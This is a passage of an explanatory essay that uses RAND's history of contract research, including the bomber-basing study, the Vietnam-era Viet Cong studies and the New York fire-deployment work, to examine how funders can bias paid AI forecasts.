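# RAND and think-tank contract research as a model for independent AI forecasting

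## What is contract research, and how does it bear on AI forecasting?

Contract research is research that an organisation carries out for a paying client, who sets the question and receives an agreed product, usually a report. RAND, an American nonprofit, began in 1946 as a research project for the US Army Air Forces and has been funded mostly by such work ever since. It says its clients do not decide its findings.

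An AI forecast is a dated or probabilistic statement about future AI capabilities, spending or effects, such as "There is a 30 percent chance that AI data centers will use a tenth of US electricity by 2032." People who make such forecasts for a living need funding, and the organisations most willing to pay often have a stake in the answer. RAND has faced a version of this problem for about eighty years.

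### What the payer controls

Research money comes as a contract, a grant or a gift, and the three differ in how much the funder gets to decide. The U.S. Code's *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021) sets out when US federal agencies must use a contract and when they must use a grant. An agency uses a contract when it mainly wants to acquire something for the government's direct benefit or use. It uses a grant when it mainly wants to support a public purpose authorized by statute and does not expect to be substantially involved in the work. If it does expect substantial involvement, it uses a cooperative agreement, which is otherwise the same as a grant.

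Universities receive money in all three forms and have to classify it, so their manuals are more concrete than the statute. The comparison below draws on the University of Illinois System's *Distinctions Among Gifts, Grants, and Contracts* and the University of Illinois' *Gift vs. Grant*.

| | Gift | Grant | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who defines the work | The recipient, within any purpose the donor names | The researcher | The client, alone or jointly with the researcher |
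| What the payer receives | An assurance that the recipient will honor the donor's intent | Progress reports and a final report | A specific product or service on set dates |
| Publication | No duty to report results to the donor | Unrestricted | The client may require review or approval |
| Unspent money | Normally stays with the recipient | The payer may reclaim it | The payer may reclaim it |

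The University of Illinois System warns its staff that some corporations and foundations call an unrestricted gift a "grant", so the terms of an agreement are a better guide to its type than its title. The table does not rank the three types by how well they protect a researcher's independence, because a contract can include the right to publish, and someone who receives a gift with no conditions may still want to please the donor in the hope of another.

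### Think tanks, research centers and independence

In the United States, a think tank usually means an organisation outside government that produces research and advice on public policy. Scholars have never agreed on a definition, according to Brookings' *Think Tanks and Governance in the United States* (2016), partly because think tanks in Germany and the Netherlands often have close ties to political parties and some countries require think tanks to have a ministry's sponsorship. The same study describes the political scientist Kent Weaver's typology. "Universities without students" are mostly privately funded and write books. Contract researchers write shorter reports for the agencies that hire them, and those agencies largely decide what they study. Advocacy think tanks repackage existing research to support a cause.

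RAND, the standard example of a contract researcher, operates four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). An FFRDC is a privately run center with a long-term tie to a US agency (its sponsor) and special access to that agency's data. *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (Gallo, 2026), an overview for Congress, counts 41 of them, of which 26 are laboratories and only 10 exist to supply studies and analysis. *R&D Spending at Federally Funded R&D Centers Holds Steady in FY 2025* (National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, 2026) reports that FFRDCs spent $31.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, 98.4 percent of it federal money.

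Independence here means being able to choose methods, reach findings and publish them without the payer's approval, even if the payer chooses the question. RAND's website says its topics are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests", though it also uses donations and a modest endowment for projects that no client has asked for. RAND describes its research as free from political or commercial pressures. Brookings uses a stricter test and calls RAND "not fully autonomous", because nearly all its revenue came from government contracts, but adds that such dependence does not necessarily distort the research. Both descriptions can be true, since RAND is describing how it conducts its studies and Brookings is describing how it is funded.

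### Five points at which a payer can affect research

An invented case makes the mechanics easier to follow. A company buys AI chips in large numbers and rents out the computing power. It is about to borrow heavily to build more data centers, and it commissions a forecasting group to estimate US demand for AI data centers five years from now. A high estimate will help with the lenders. (The same company, bargaining with its chip supplier over price, might prefer a low one. What a payer wants from a forecast depends on what the forecast is for.)

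The company chooses the question, and asks how much capacity the country will need if businesses keep adopting AI at the present pace. Even if the forecasters answer honestly, the lenders won't learn what happens if adoption stalls, or whether customers will pay enough to cover the cost of the buildings. The company also chooses the forecasters, and may pick a group known for high forecasts.

A neighboring field offers some evidence on how much this stage matters. *Evaluation under contract* (LSE GV314 Group and Page, 2014) surveyed 204 academics, most of whom had recently evaluated policies for British government departments. When the department set the research questions, 50 percent of the reports supported the policy, compared with 23 percent when the academics set them alone. The groups are small (80 and 43 reports), and departments may have left the framing to academics mainly on policies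 they cared less about, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the wording of the questions. Food research offers a cruder sign of the same effect. According to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*, Fabbri and colleagues found that 40 percent of the food industry's sponsored projects concerned lack of physical activity, while 10 percent concerned highly processed food.

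A client can also influence a forecast's assumptions, which largely determine the result. Suppose the group uses a simple model in which demand after five years equals today's demand times (*g*/*e*)⁵, where *g* is the yearly growth in the use of AI and *e* is the yearly gain in the work a data center does with the same capacity. If use doubles each year (*g* = 2) and efficiency improves by half (*e* = 1.5), demand grows 4.2-fold. If *e* is 1.7, demand grows only 2.3-fold. Nobody knows next year's efficiency gain to that precision, let alone the gain four years later. A client that supplies its own engineers' figure of 1.5 in good faith therefore nearly doubles the forecast compared with a figure of 1.7. Some of the British academics described something equivalent in evaluations. One reported that officials changed the entire sample of case studies so that the people most sympathetic to the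 policy were more likely to be included.

Outsiders usually look for interference in the findings. Our company reads the draft and asks the group to lead the summary with the high scenario and move the low one to an appendix. Such requests are common. In the survey by LSE GV314 Group and Page, 52 percent of respondents said the department had asked for at least one substantial change to their findings. Of the 89 academics who described their response, 20 percent simply made the changes, 5 percent made none and 74 percent reached a compromise.

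The effect of the requests is less clear. Academics who complied in full were, if anything, less likely to have written a supportive report than those who received no request, though there were too few cases to conclude much. Respondents who reported pressure at two or more stages did not produce significantly more supportive reports than the rest. Many said that they gave way on wording but not on substance. The survey relied on their own accounts, and researchers would like to believe this about themselves.

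A client can mislead people by choosing which reports to release, even if it changes nothing in them. If a company commissions forecasts from three honest groups and shows its lenders only the highest, the lenders get a biased picture even though each group did good work. Whether the company can do this depends on the contract, which may give the client a right of review or approval. According to Brookings, the agency that orders a study from contract researchers often decides whether to make it public. Governments can also publish a report and disown it. One British academic began a study under a Labour government, finished it under the coalition that followed, and saw it "buried" among historical research on the department's website.

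The last of these is self-censorship, which means avoiding questions or findings that a payer would dislike, without being asked to. For example, a group that has pleased a company and wants another contract might put off a junior forecaster's proposed paper on whether data centers are overbuilt. The Quincy Institute's *Big Ideas and Big Money* cites interviews by Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas with people who work in or fund nuclear-policy think tanks. One grant manager told them that recipients know they might not get money next time if they are "very disloyal". The Quincy Institute is itself a think tank that campaigns against a militarized US foreign policy, and interviews with some dozens of people in one field cannot show how common self-censorship is among think tanks generally. Measuring it would be hard, because a paper that nobody proposed leaves no draft or email asking for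 changes. It can happen with grants and gifts as easily as with contracts.

### Why AI forecasts are exposed

Medicine has studied how funders influence research for longer than most fields have. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (Bero and Grundy, 2016) reports that industry funding biases studies of drugs, tobacco, food and chemicals toward the sponsor's product, even after reviewers control for other biases in the methods. The bias can enter through the framing of the question, the conduct of the study, or incomplete reporting. It occurs even though the field uses control groups and written protocols. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for those protocols, calls on researchers to state what authority the funder has over design, conduct, analysis and reporting.

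A forecast of AI progress is much less constrained, because the forecaster decides which past trend is relevant, whether it will change, and how far to trust experts who disagree with each other. In the data-center example, one competent forecaster could defend 4.2 and another 2.3, and a reader who sees only the result cannot tell whether the client influenced it.

The other check on a forecaster, calibration, works too slowly for long-range AI forecasts. Calibration is the usual test, and it requires that about three quarters of the events she calls 75 percent likely come true. Suppose she privately thinks 60 percent and, with the client in mind, writes 75. If 60 is right, the error will eventually show up in her record, but it takes about 40 independent forecasts before a gap of 15 points exceeds two standard errors (the square root of 0.6 × 0.4/*n* falls to 0.075 at *n* ≈ 43). Few forecasters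 have 40 resolved questions on long-range AI developments, and the questions are not independent, since one surprise in the pace of AI would push most of them the same way. By the time enough questions resolve, the client has paid the invoice, and the loan, law or budget that the forecast supported may be years old.

Those who pay for AI forecasts may also have a stake in the results. An AI developer raising money gains from forecasts of rapid progress and may lose from forecasts of serious harm, if those bring regulation. Investors hold shares whose price moves with expectations. Government departments have budgets and policies that rest on one view of the future. A donor who gives because AI looks dangerous, or because it looks like a cure for poverty, has less reason to keep giving if progress is slow. These interests favor different forecasts, so there is no general rule for adjusting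 a paid forecast up or down.

Forecasters have their own convictions about AI, but Bero and Grundy argue that funding biases research in a way that researchers' beliefs do not. Researchers cannot shed their beliefs, and different researchers hold opposing ones, so their errors do not all run in the same direction. Sponsorship amplifies whichever view suits the sponsor. A funder who supports only forecasters expecting fast progress changes what the public hears, even without corrupting any of them.

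However, payers often need the truth. A company deciding how many chips to order loses money on a flattering forecast. LSE GV314 Group and Page make the same point about governments, arguing that biased research defeats the purpose of commissioning an evaluation. This argument is strongest when the client will use the forecast for its own decisions and weakest when it wants to persuade someone else. A single report can serve both uses, as the data-center estimate would if the company planned its purchases with it and then gave it to the lenders.

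### Why RAND is a useful case

RAND has existed long enough, and under enough scrutiny, to show how these pressures work out over decades, which no AI forecasting group has. The Quincy Institute counts more than $1.4 billion in US government payments to RAND between 2019 and 2023, so it clearly depends on one payer. RAND also has written rules, including one against accepting money from firms whose main business is supplying the Defense Department, and its FFRDCs are subject to federal regulations on conflicts of interest. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has also reviewed the Defense Department's study and analysis centers, as Gallo describes.

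RAND is an imperfect model for AI forecasting. Its largest client is a government that returns every year, whereas a forecasting group may depend on a few companies or a single foundation. RAND publishes most of its research free of charge, but it also does classified work that the public cannot check.

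## How did RAND begin, and how much freedom did its first contract give?

RAND spent its first two years inside Douglas Aircraft, a company that sold aircraft to RAND's client. General Henry "Hap" Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces in the Second World War, wanted civilian scientists to keep working on military problems after the war. *The Cold War, RAND, and the generation of knowledge, 1946-1962* (Hounshell, 1997) describes the October 1945 meeting where Arnold and his advisers planned the project. Edward Bowles, an MIT researcher who advised the Air Forces, attended with three men from Douglas: its president, Donald Douglas, its chief engineer, Arthur Raymond, and engineer Franklin Collbohm, who went on to run RAND until 1967. According to Invention & Technology's *How Rand Invented The Postwar World*, Project RAND began that December and became a separate division of Douglas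 in March 1946, which is why histories give either year as the start.

### Two years at Douglas

*The future of the not-for-profit corporations* (Smith, 1967) explains that the government looked outside its own ranks because agencies had no staff for tasks such as evaluating weapons, and civil service rules made it hard to recruit any. Commercial firms had the staff, but agencies feared that these firms would have a conflict of interest. Douglas was such a firm. In a talk of about 1955, a speaker for RAND described the arrangement as a matter of expediency. He added that a council of aircraft company executives had governed the project, so manufacturers oversaw an office whose job was to advise the Air Forces on what to buy.

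RAND's client chose the topic of its first study and set the deadline. General Curtis LeMay, then in charge of research and development on the Air Staff, knew that the Navy had commissioned two companies to report on satellites. Partly to get ahead of the Navy, he gave RAND three weeks to study whether satellites were feasible, and RAND delivered its report two days before the Navy's. Bruno Augenstein, who worked on RAND's space research for decades, tells the story in RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996), a booklet for the project's fiftieth anniversary. The study was good work but drew little attention in 1946. It looked prophetic after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik eleven years later.

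Douglas's complaint ended the arrangement. By 1948, Hounshell writes, its managers had concluded that hosting RAND was hurting their chances of winning aircraft orders, because RAND advised the Air Force while working inside one of the bidders and had privileged access to the buyer. This would now be called an organizational conflict of interest, and the appearance of one was enough to worry Douglas, whether or not the company ever influenced a study. RAND's researchers also had reason to leave, because they felt increasingly out of place in a company organized around products.

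The separation from Douglas took most of a year. According to INFORMS's *RAND Corporation*, a history from the professional society for operations research, the Air Force's Chief of Staff approved the plan in February 1948, RAND became a nonprofit corporation on 14 May, and the Project RAND contract moved to the new corporation on 1 November. A board of trustees from industry, public affairs and universities took over from the aircraft executives, so industry still had seats but no longer governed RAND alone.

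### The Ford Foundation's loans

A research contractor pays salaries and rent before it collects from its client, so it needs cash to cover the gap. Douglas had plenty, but the new corporation had about two hundred professionals to pay, no shareholders to invest, and little collateral for a bank loan.

The Ford Foundation filled the gap with an interest-free loan and guaranteed another from a private bank. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of American donors, has published two accounts of the sums. *RAND Corporation* puts Ford's own loan at $1 million, not counting the guarantee, while another of the association's histories says the loan and guarantee together supplied $1 million in operating capital. Either way, RAND soon had the credit to construct its own building in Santa Monica.

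In 1952 Ford enlarged the loan so that RAND could study subjects beyond its military work, including computers, industrial cost analysis and social problems. By the mid-1950s RAND was also putting some of its earnings from government contracts into private research. RAND could spend this money on questions that no client had asked, though the sums were small compared with the Air Force's funding.

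Ford's help gave RAND only limited independence. It could carry RAND through a late payment or a dispute over terms, which is important for a research group with one large client. But RAND had to repay the loans, and most of the income it could use for that came from the Air Force.

### What the contract asked for

LeMay's office wrote the one-sentence work statement in 1946, and RAND's speaker read it aloud in the 1955 talk. It defined Project RAND as an open-ended program of research on "the broad subject of air warfare", meant to advise the Air Force on "preferred methods, techniques, and instrumentalities". It specified no reports or delivery dates. Project RAND was therefore legally a contract, but RAND had nearly as much freedom to define the work as it would have had under a grant.

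The speaker singled out "preferred" as the key word and explained that RAND and the Air Force both used it in the economist's sense, in which a method is preferred if it does a given job at the lowest cost or yields the most capability for a given budget. This gave RAND a standard for judging its own recommendations that did not depend on what any particular general wanted to hear, though it did not specify what the job was.

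RAND's analysts soon ran into that gap, which they called the specification problem. Their first large attempt at a "systems analysis", a comparison of whole weapon systems under many conditions, dealt with bombing the Soviet Union. Edwin Paxson's team calculated results for more than 400,000 configurations of bombers and bombs. According to Hounshell, RAND's researchers kept returning to the question of what exactly they were optimizing, and what they ought to be. Calculation could not answer that question and the contract did not, so the analysts had room to propose their own answer.

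It is less certain where the promise of independence was written down. Hounshell quotes the contract as promising the Air Force "independent objective analyses", but he takes the wording from a RAND analyst's 1960 memo. The 1955 speaker read the same phrase from Air Force Regulation 20-9, the service's own rules for dealing with RAND. If he was right about the source, the promise was weaker than it looks, because the Air Force could change its regulation on its own but not a contract.

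### Who chose the studies

According to the anniversary booklet, perhaps the most important of the founders' principles was that RAND would determine its own subjects "as much as possible". RAND wrote the booklet half a century later to celebrate the partnership. The 1955 talk is closer to the events and gives a more mixed picture of how subjects were chosen.

A committee of RAND's director, his two associates and the heads of its seven technical divisions continually reviewed the research program. The Air Force did not approve each study, but it could make its wishes known in many ways. Officers at headquarters and in the commands were in constant contact with RAND's staff and sent them requests. About 1954 the Air Force also set up a Military Advisory Group, whose members included its directors of plans and intelligence. The group met with RAND twice a year to discuss the program, and the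 Air Staff's main agencies sent the group lists of long-range problems for RAND to study.

RAND was already studying most of the problems on those lists or had scheduled them. The speaker offered this as a sign that RAND understood what its client needed, but the overlap could also mean that RAND had come to share the client's view of which problems mattered.

RAND's response to work it did not want is a better test of its freedom, and the record is mixed. In 1946 General Carl Spaatz suggested that RAND study air defense, and the Air Force's scientific advisers consulted RAND before replying that it could and would take the job. About 1953 the Air Force asked RAND for research on logistics, the supply and maintenance of its forces. RAND answered that it had almost no competence in the field and recommended that somebody else do the work. The Air Force made what the speaker called "compelling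 arguments", and RAND set up a logistics program. A year or so later the Air Force's supply command was pressing RAND to move into maintenance faster than it had planned.

RAND did refuse another request. After its work on long-range missiles helped persuade the Air Force to build them, senior officials and officers informally asked Collbohm whether RAND would become the missile program's systems engineer, the organization that fits the parts of a weapon together. Collbohm refused at once because he thought the role would change RAND unacceptably, and an engineering company, Ramo-Wooldridge, took it instead. Augenstein recalls that some colleagues thought Collbohm was overstating the danger. But the job would have made RAND partly responsible for a weapon it was also supposed to judge, and RAND had left Douglas to escape a similar position.

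These cases suggest that RAND could refuse a role more easily than it could refuse a subject. It could also start work unasked. In the 1955 talk, the speaker described a new project on how air power might serve in limited wars and in foreign policy, which RAND had begun because it expected the Air Force to need the answers.

### Publication

RAND was only partly free to publish without the Air Force's approval. The Air Force encouraged it to release unclassified results, and the contract let it arrange to have books published. By the mid-1950s sixteen had come out, mostly on the Soviet Union, economics and mathematics. RAND's staff wrote about a hundred unclassified papers a year, and it placed reports in 40 libraries around the country, where other libraries could borrow them.

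Much of the work that mattered most to the Air Force appeared in major technical reports, ten to fifteen a year, which circulated only within the armed services and to other agencies and companies with a need to know. Outsiders could therefore judge RAND's mathematics but usually not its advice on bombers. The Air Force sometimes delayed even reports it meant to circulate. In the late 1950s the Air Staff held back RAND's studies of limited nuclear war for a time because they went against prevailing thinking.

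### The bomber bases

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help choose locations for new overseas bomber bases. The early jet bombers had a short range, so many of them had to be based near the Soviet Union to reach their targets. Carl Builder, a RAND defense analyst who described the study in the anniversary booklet, says the Air Force expected a plan that would make the bombers as effective as possible. The planners assumed they would have enough warning of a Soviet attack to launch their own bombers before it arrived, which in practice meant they were planning to strike first.

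Albert Wohlstetter led the RAND team that took up the request. His group visited the bases of Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, and brought in experts on protecting aircraft on the ground. They came to doubt the assumption about warning. If the Soviet Union attacked by surprise, the bombers nearest to it would be the easiest to destroy. So the team asked instead how to base the force so that enough of it would survive an attack to strike back.

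An example with invented numbers shows how much an analyst's recommendation can depend on the question. Suppose a fixed budget buys either 100 bombers on forward bases, or 60 bombers in the United States plus the tanker aircraft to refuel them on the way. If warning comes in time, every bomber takes off, and the forward bases do better. If the attack is a surprise, suppose that 10 of the forward bombers survive and 45 of those at home. If the probability of timely warning is *p*, an average of 100*p* + 10(1 − *p*) bombers take off from the forward bases and 60*p* + 45(1 − *p*) from the home bases. The forward bases do better only if *p* is above about 47 percent. The Air Force's question had in effect set *p* at 100 percent, so an analyst who accepted it would have recommended the forward bases even with correct arithmetic.

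The average may be the wrong thing to compare anyway, because the attacker largely decides whether an attack is a surprise, and a Soviet planner would try for surprise. He would be deterred by the number of bombers left after a surprise attack, 45 or 10.

The team advised the Air Force to protect its critical facilities against atomic attack and to move bombers farther back or home to the United States, relying more on long-range aircraft and refueling in flight. That meant abandoning or fortifying many overseas bases. Many officers disliked the idea, and the researchers made themselves unpopular by arguing for it aggressively.

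Several features of RAND's arrangement with the Air Force made this possible, most importantly the broad work statement. The contract asked RAND to recommend preferred methods of air warfare, which covered a report on whether bases would survive. If it had asked only for a list of base sites, the Air Force could have refused that report. The contract also paid for a continuing program, so the team could spend years on the problem (RAND dates the main report to 1954) without having to win its next job from officers annoyed by its work.

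RAND also had access to the Air Force's operations, intelligence and plans, without which Wohlstetter's group could hardly have shown how exposed the bombers were. It gave briefings at every level of the service, and its formal recommendations went to a senior officer on the Air Staff, who passed them to the proper agency for action. RAND could therefore take an unwelcome finding to several audiences, which a consultant who reported to one office could not have done.

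The study's advice could have been less welcome to the Air Force. It still called for a large bomber force, with more tankers and stronger bases, and the Air Force would gain if its aircraft survived. The analysts had changed the Air Force's question to one that served its interests better. A recommendation for fewer bombers and more Navy submarines would have been a harder test of the freedom the contract gave.

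The advice did not take effect at once, either. On its website, RAND credits the team with "shifting the U.S. from a first-strike to a second-strike posture", while INFORMS says only that the study "helped shift" American thinking. Jim Digby, a RAND analyst and manager for 40 years, gives the most specific account in the anniversary booklet. He writes that the Air Force resisted the recommendations at the time and heeded them years later for a different weapon, around 1960, when Harry Rowen of RAND made the case for putting the new Atlas missile in underground silos.

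Hounshell complains that several well-known accounts tell RAND's story mainly through the basing study. He compares this to describing an elephant from its tail. Because the study is so famous, it is a poor guide to how often RAND's analysts rewrote a client's question. In the 1946 satellite report, for example, they answered the question as asked.

Builder credits RAND's reputation for innovation more to people who were willing to fight for their ideas than to the research environment. He writes that researchers with new ideas often had to face attacks from their specialist colleagues, and then managers nervous about challenging the client, before they could argue with the Air Force. By his account, some of the pressure to please the Air Force came from inside RAND, and a broad contract did little to relieve it.

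## Did taking on more clients make RAND more independent?

Taking on more clients gave RAND some protection against any one of them but took away some of its freedom to choose its own work. When RAND began, the Air Force supplied 95 percent of its outside funding. By 1959 the share had fallen to 68 percent, according to Prasad and Schneider's *When RAND Made Magic in Santa Monica*. RAND now has more than 380 funders, but most of its money still comes from the US government, so the protection depends on how independently government agencies act from one another.

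### The quarrel with the Air Force

In the late 1950s the Navy was developing Polaris, a submarine-launched nuclear missile. Polaris competed with the Air Force's bombers as a deterrent to the Soviet Union, and therefore for money. The Air Force commissioned RAND to study Polaris, expecting a report in favor of bombers, but RAND concluded that Polaris was better. In 1959 another RAND study challenged the B-70, a new bomber the Air Force wanted. These findings were a harder test of RAND's independence than the bomber-base study had been.

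The Air Force froze RAND's budget in 1959. Prasad and Schneider think the disputes were "presumably" part of the reason, but they note that the Air Force's own budget was also shrinking. RAND's managers may not have known the reason either. A client doesn't have to explain a freeze, and analysts can infer for themselves which studies to avoid.

RAND found other clients, including the Atomic Energy Commission, NASA, the National Institutes of Health, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) and two offices that worked for the Secretary of Defense. Those two offices could use findings that the Air Force disliked, because a Secretary choosing between the Navy's missile and the Air Force's bomber wants to know which is better. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary in 1961, hired a group of RAND analysts to help him make such choices.

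None of these clients could protect RAND from Congress. In 1958 RAND published *Strategic Surrender*, a study of the conditions under which countries had surrendered. Several senators with presidential ambitions presented it as a sign that the Eisenhower administration was weak on defense, and the Senate voted 88 to 2 to prohibit federal funding for studies of an American surrender. The ban applied to every federal agency, so RAND could not get around it by taking the subject to a different one. RAND's managers now had to consider how politicians might misread a study before releasing it.

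The new clients also took up more of RAND's attention. Each expected a different standard of work and tolerated a different amount of improvisation, and starting a contract with a new client took far more effort than starting another study for the Air Force. In the 1950s, by Prasad and Schneider's figures, the Air Force's contracts accounted for 56 percent of RAND's work and other sponsors' for 7 percent, which left more than a third for research of RAND's own choosing. (That seems a lot for an organisation whose own earnings were small. It may include studies that the Air Force's broad contract paid for without anyone in the Air Force having asked for them.)

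RAND's present contracts are much narrower than the Air Force's one-sentence work statement of 1946. According to RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2025, its contracts specify what work it will do, in what stages, and when the client will receive the final report. An analyst today who decided, as Albert Wohlstetter did, that the client had asked the wrong question would have less room to spend years on a better one unless the client agreed to change the contract.

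Prasad and Schneider blame diversification for much of RAND's decline as a center of scientific discovery. They acknowledge that in the same years RAND's first generation of scientists left and the Defense Department cut its spending on basic research. Their evidence cannot separate the effects of these changes from those of diversification, but their point about the burden of dealing with many clients doesn't depend on what caused the decline.

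### Gouré's studies of the Viet Cong

Several Pentagon offices paid for RAND's research during the Vietnam War, but having several clients did little to help findings that none of them could use. The fullest account is Mai Elliott's *RAND in Southeast Asia*, which three historians review in Martini, Brigham and colleagues (2010), *Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia*. RAND commissioned the book, and Elliott had worked for RAND in Saigon as an interviewer. RAND had already destroyed much of its internal correspondence in a clear-out of files, so she relied heavily on interviews with former staff, some of whom had reason to distance themselves from the project she describes.

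The project began in late 1963, when Harry Rowen, a Pentagon official who had started his career at RAND, found money for a study of why people joined the Viet Cong, the Communist-led insurgents in South Vietnam. Two academics, Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, spent most of 1964 on it and interviewed captured insurgents. They concluded that the Viet Cong were disciplined, believed they were fighting for social justice and land for the peasants, and already governed much of the countryside. They also found that American and South Vietnamese firepower was driving peasants to join.

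Zasloff and Donnell briefed General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, and then officials in Washington. Rowen recalled telling a colleague after the Washington briefing that the United States had signed up with the side that was going to lose. RAND published the report in March 1965, the month American ground combat troops arrived. The people who had paid for the research did not welcome its finding, and the war expanded anyway.

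RAND's reaction to this failure did more damage than the client did. Some senior managers decided that its work had to be "actionable", meaning that officials could act on it. Guy Pauker, a political scientist who ran many of its projects, proposed using the interviews to find out what the Viet Cong feared instead of what motivated them. Leon Gouré, a specialist on the Soviet Union, took over the project. According to Martini and colleagues, he visited Vietnam briefly in the autumn of 1964, skimmed the interviews, and concluded that the Viet Cong feared American air power above all.

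Gouré later reported that the evidence contained no case of someone joining the insurgency directly because bombing or shelling had hurt civilians. He argued that villagers blamed the Viet Cong for attracting the bombs. He also counted the flight of refugees as an advantage, because it shrank the economy that supported the insurgents.

The interviews could not support so strong a conclusion. The interviewers talked to prisoners and defectors, so they missed anyone who had joined because of a bombing and was still fighting. A prisoner might also hesitate to tell his captors' employees that bombing had turned him against their side. Zasloff and Donnell had used the same kind of interviews, so their conclusions were open to some of the same doubts. Two teams at RAND drew nearly opposite conclusions from similar material, which shows how much room the analysts had to interpret it.

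RAND's research budget for Vietnam rose from $100,000 to $1 million almost overnight after Gouré's first report, and much of the new money came from the Air Force. The timing suggests a reward, although the United States was also sending large numbers of troops to Vietnam that year, and the budget would probably have grown anyway. The growth of Gouré's project in particular is more telling, because the Air Force did not need to alter any report if it could pay for more work by the analyst whose results it liked.

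The Air Force was not the formal client for all of this work. Gouré, Russo and Scott (1966) wrote *Some findings of the Viet Cong motivation and morale study*, which covers interviews from the second half of 1965, for two other parts of the Pentagon, ARPA and the office for international security affairs. RAND's Vietnam research therefore had at least three formal clients, but all three belonged to the department that was fighting the war, so none of them had much reason to pay for a second opinion.

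Colleagues who had conducted or read the interviews protested that Gouré was misreading them. RAND asked another researcher, Konrad Kellen, to review the evidence. In September 1966 Kellen wrote to Gouré and asked whether anyone could guarantee that villagers would not join the Viet Cong when bombed. Kellen later told Elliott that Gouré had been "extremely partisan", in an interview included in Gladwell's podcast episode *Saigon, 1965*. RAND then sent a manager, Gus Shubert, to Saigon, where he found a demoralized office and decided that Gouré's methods were shabby.

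The objections took effect slowly. Gouré was briefing McNamara, members of Congress and reporters, and Shubert could not control what he told them. RAND withdrew him from Vietnam in April 1967, about two years after his reports began to circulate. By then Walt Rostow, an adviser to President Lyndon Johnson, had used them to write optimistic speeches for the president. Even Westmoreland thought Gouré's optimism somewhat extreme.

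It is hard to say how much of the episode money explains. Gouré's father had fled the Soviet Union, and Gouré's earlier reports on Soviet civil defense had been alarming enough to please the Air Force. He may have believed everything he wrote. RAND's managers could still have asked for the objections before he briefed the Secretary of Defense, but they had a financial reason not to.

Other analysts had more freedom than Gouré's story suggests. Gerald Hickey, an anthropologist, offended people in the Pentagon with a 1962 report that criticized a program of fortified villages, but stayed on RAND's payroll in Vietnam longer than any other researcher. Edwin Moise, one of the reviewers, concludes that RAND rarely stopped its staff from working on unwelcome subjects but sometimes made it difficult to release the results, even as classified reports. In 1966 David Mozingo wrote a paper predicting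 that North Vietnam would be able to launch an offensive in the South. RAND kept it in internal review so long that Mozingo thought the reviewers wanted to bury it. RAND released the paper after the Tet offensive of 1968 had proved him right.

The Pentagon could speed up a report's release as easily as RAND could delay it. In April 1970 RAND published a confidential study in which Stephen Hosmer predicted that the Communists would kill very large numbers of people if they won in Vietnam. Colleagues thought his reasoning was badly flawed. A month later the Pentagon declassified the study and gave it to the press, and in June a commercial publisher agreed to print it as a book.

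### The leak of the Pentagon Papers

In October 1969, six RAND researchers published a newspaper letter calling for the United States to withdraw from Vietnam within a year. Four others replied with a letter opposing withdrawal. Moise points out that the first group had done considerably more work on Vietnam than the second.

Much of the staff was furious with the six. Some argued that RAND served the government as a lawyer serves a client, and that anyone who felt so strongly should resign. They also feared that the letter would cost RAND its Air Force funding. A lawyer owes the client loyalty in public and candor in private. RAND had a different duty, because it promised the Air Force objective analysis. Analysts had been able to dissent safely as long as they did so inside RAND, and many seem to have thought that the promise of objectivity applied only to what they told the client.

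In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst, gave the press the Pentagon Papers, a huge collection of classified material about the Vietnam War. Martini and colleagues describe the effect on RAND as nearly devastating, and for a time the leak seemed to threaten its existence.

RAND's analysts could do their most valuable work only because the government let them read classified information, and it could withdraw that permission from all of them at once. RAND's defense clients would then have lost interest at the same time, since each was buying research that depended on that access. Having more offices paying RAND therefore did little to reduce the threat.

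The military also used its control over access on a smaller scale. In 1971 the American command in Vietnam barred David Elliott, a RAND researcher and Mai Elliott's husband, from entering the country for a new round of interviews. It took pressure from White House staff to overrule the command. This was one of the clearer cases in which divisions within the government helped RAND.

### New York City's police and fire stations

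RAND's trustees had already decided to look beyond defense. Franklin Collbohm, RAND's president, had kept 95 percent of its effort on military research, according to Time's *Top Hand at Rand*. In 1965 he turned down a federal education official's request for research on teaching. On 14 July 1966 the trustees voted to end the exclusively military focus, according to the Grantome grant database's abstract for a study by the historian David Jardini. The next year they pushed Collbohm out and replaced him with Rowen, the official who had commissioned the Viet Cong study. Counting RAND's clients would not capture his move from RAND to its client and back.

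By 1972 almost half of RAND's projects concerned social science. Its researchers went on to study health insurance, housing and the care of veterans. The first big test of this work was in New York City, where RAND set up a separate organisation, the New York City-RAND Institute, to advise the city's departments.

Mayor John Lindsay asked RAND to help reform the police during scandals over drugs, corruption and brutality. RAND found that when the department charged an officer with a crime or with abusing a citizen, fewer than 5 percent of cases led to more than a reprimand. Somebody leaked the findings to the *New York Times*. The police unions treated RAND as the mayor's mouthpiece and, Prasad and Schneider write, pressured it into a retraction. The unions paid RAND nothing, but a city government has to work with its police, so a group that is not a client can still influence what a city's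 consultant publishes. Prasad and Schneider believe that this experience and the dispute over *Strategic Surrender* made RAND more cautious about what it released.

The fire department's project lasted longer and caused a worse dispute. From 1968, as the number of alarms rose steeply, the department and the Institute worked together on how many fire companies (crews with their engines or ladder trucks) the city needed and where to put them. In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 companies and moved seven others, according to the project's own report, *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*.

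One of the tools was a model of how long fire companies take to reach a fire. RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) gives the model's inputs as the area of a region, the number of companies stationed there, the alarm rate, and the total time companies spend on each alarm. The last two determine how many companies are busy at any moment. RAND acknowledged that the city had based its recent changes partly on this analysis.

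A simplified version shows where people have to make a decision that such a model can't make for them. The average distance to the nearest free company is roughly proportional to √(*A*/*n*), where *A* is the area and *n* is the number of free companies. Suppose a dense district covers 4 square miles, a spread-out one covers 16, and each has 16 free companies. The average distances are then proportional to 0.50 and 1.00. Closing four companies in each district raises these figures to 0.58 and 1.15, so the average trip lengthens half as much in the dense district. If the goal people choose is to keep trips short across the map, they will close companies in the dense district.

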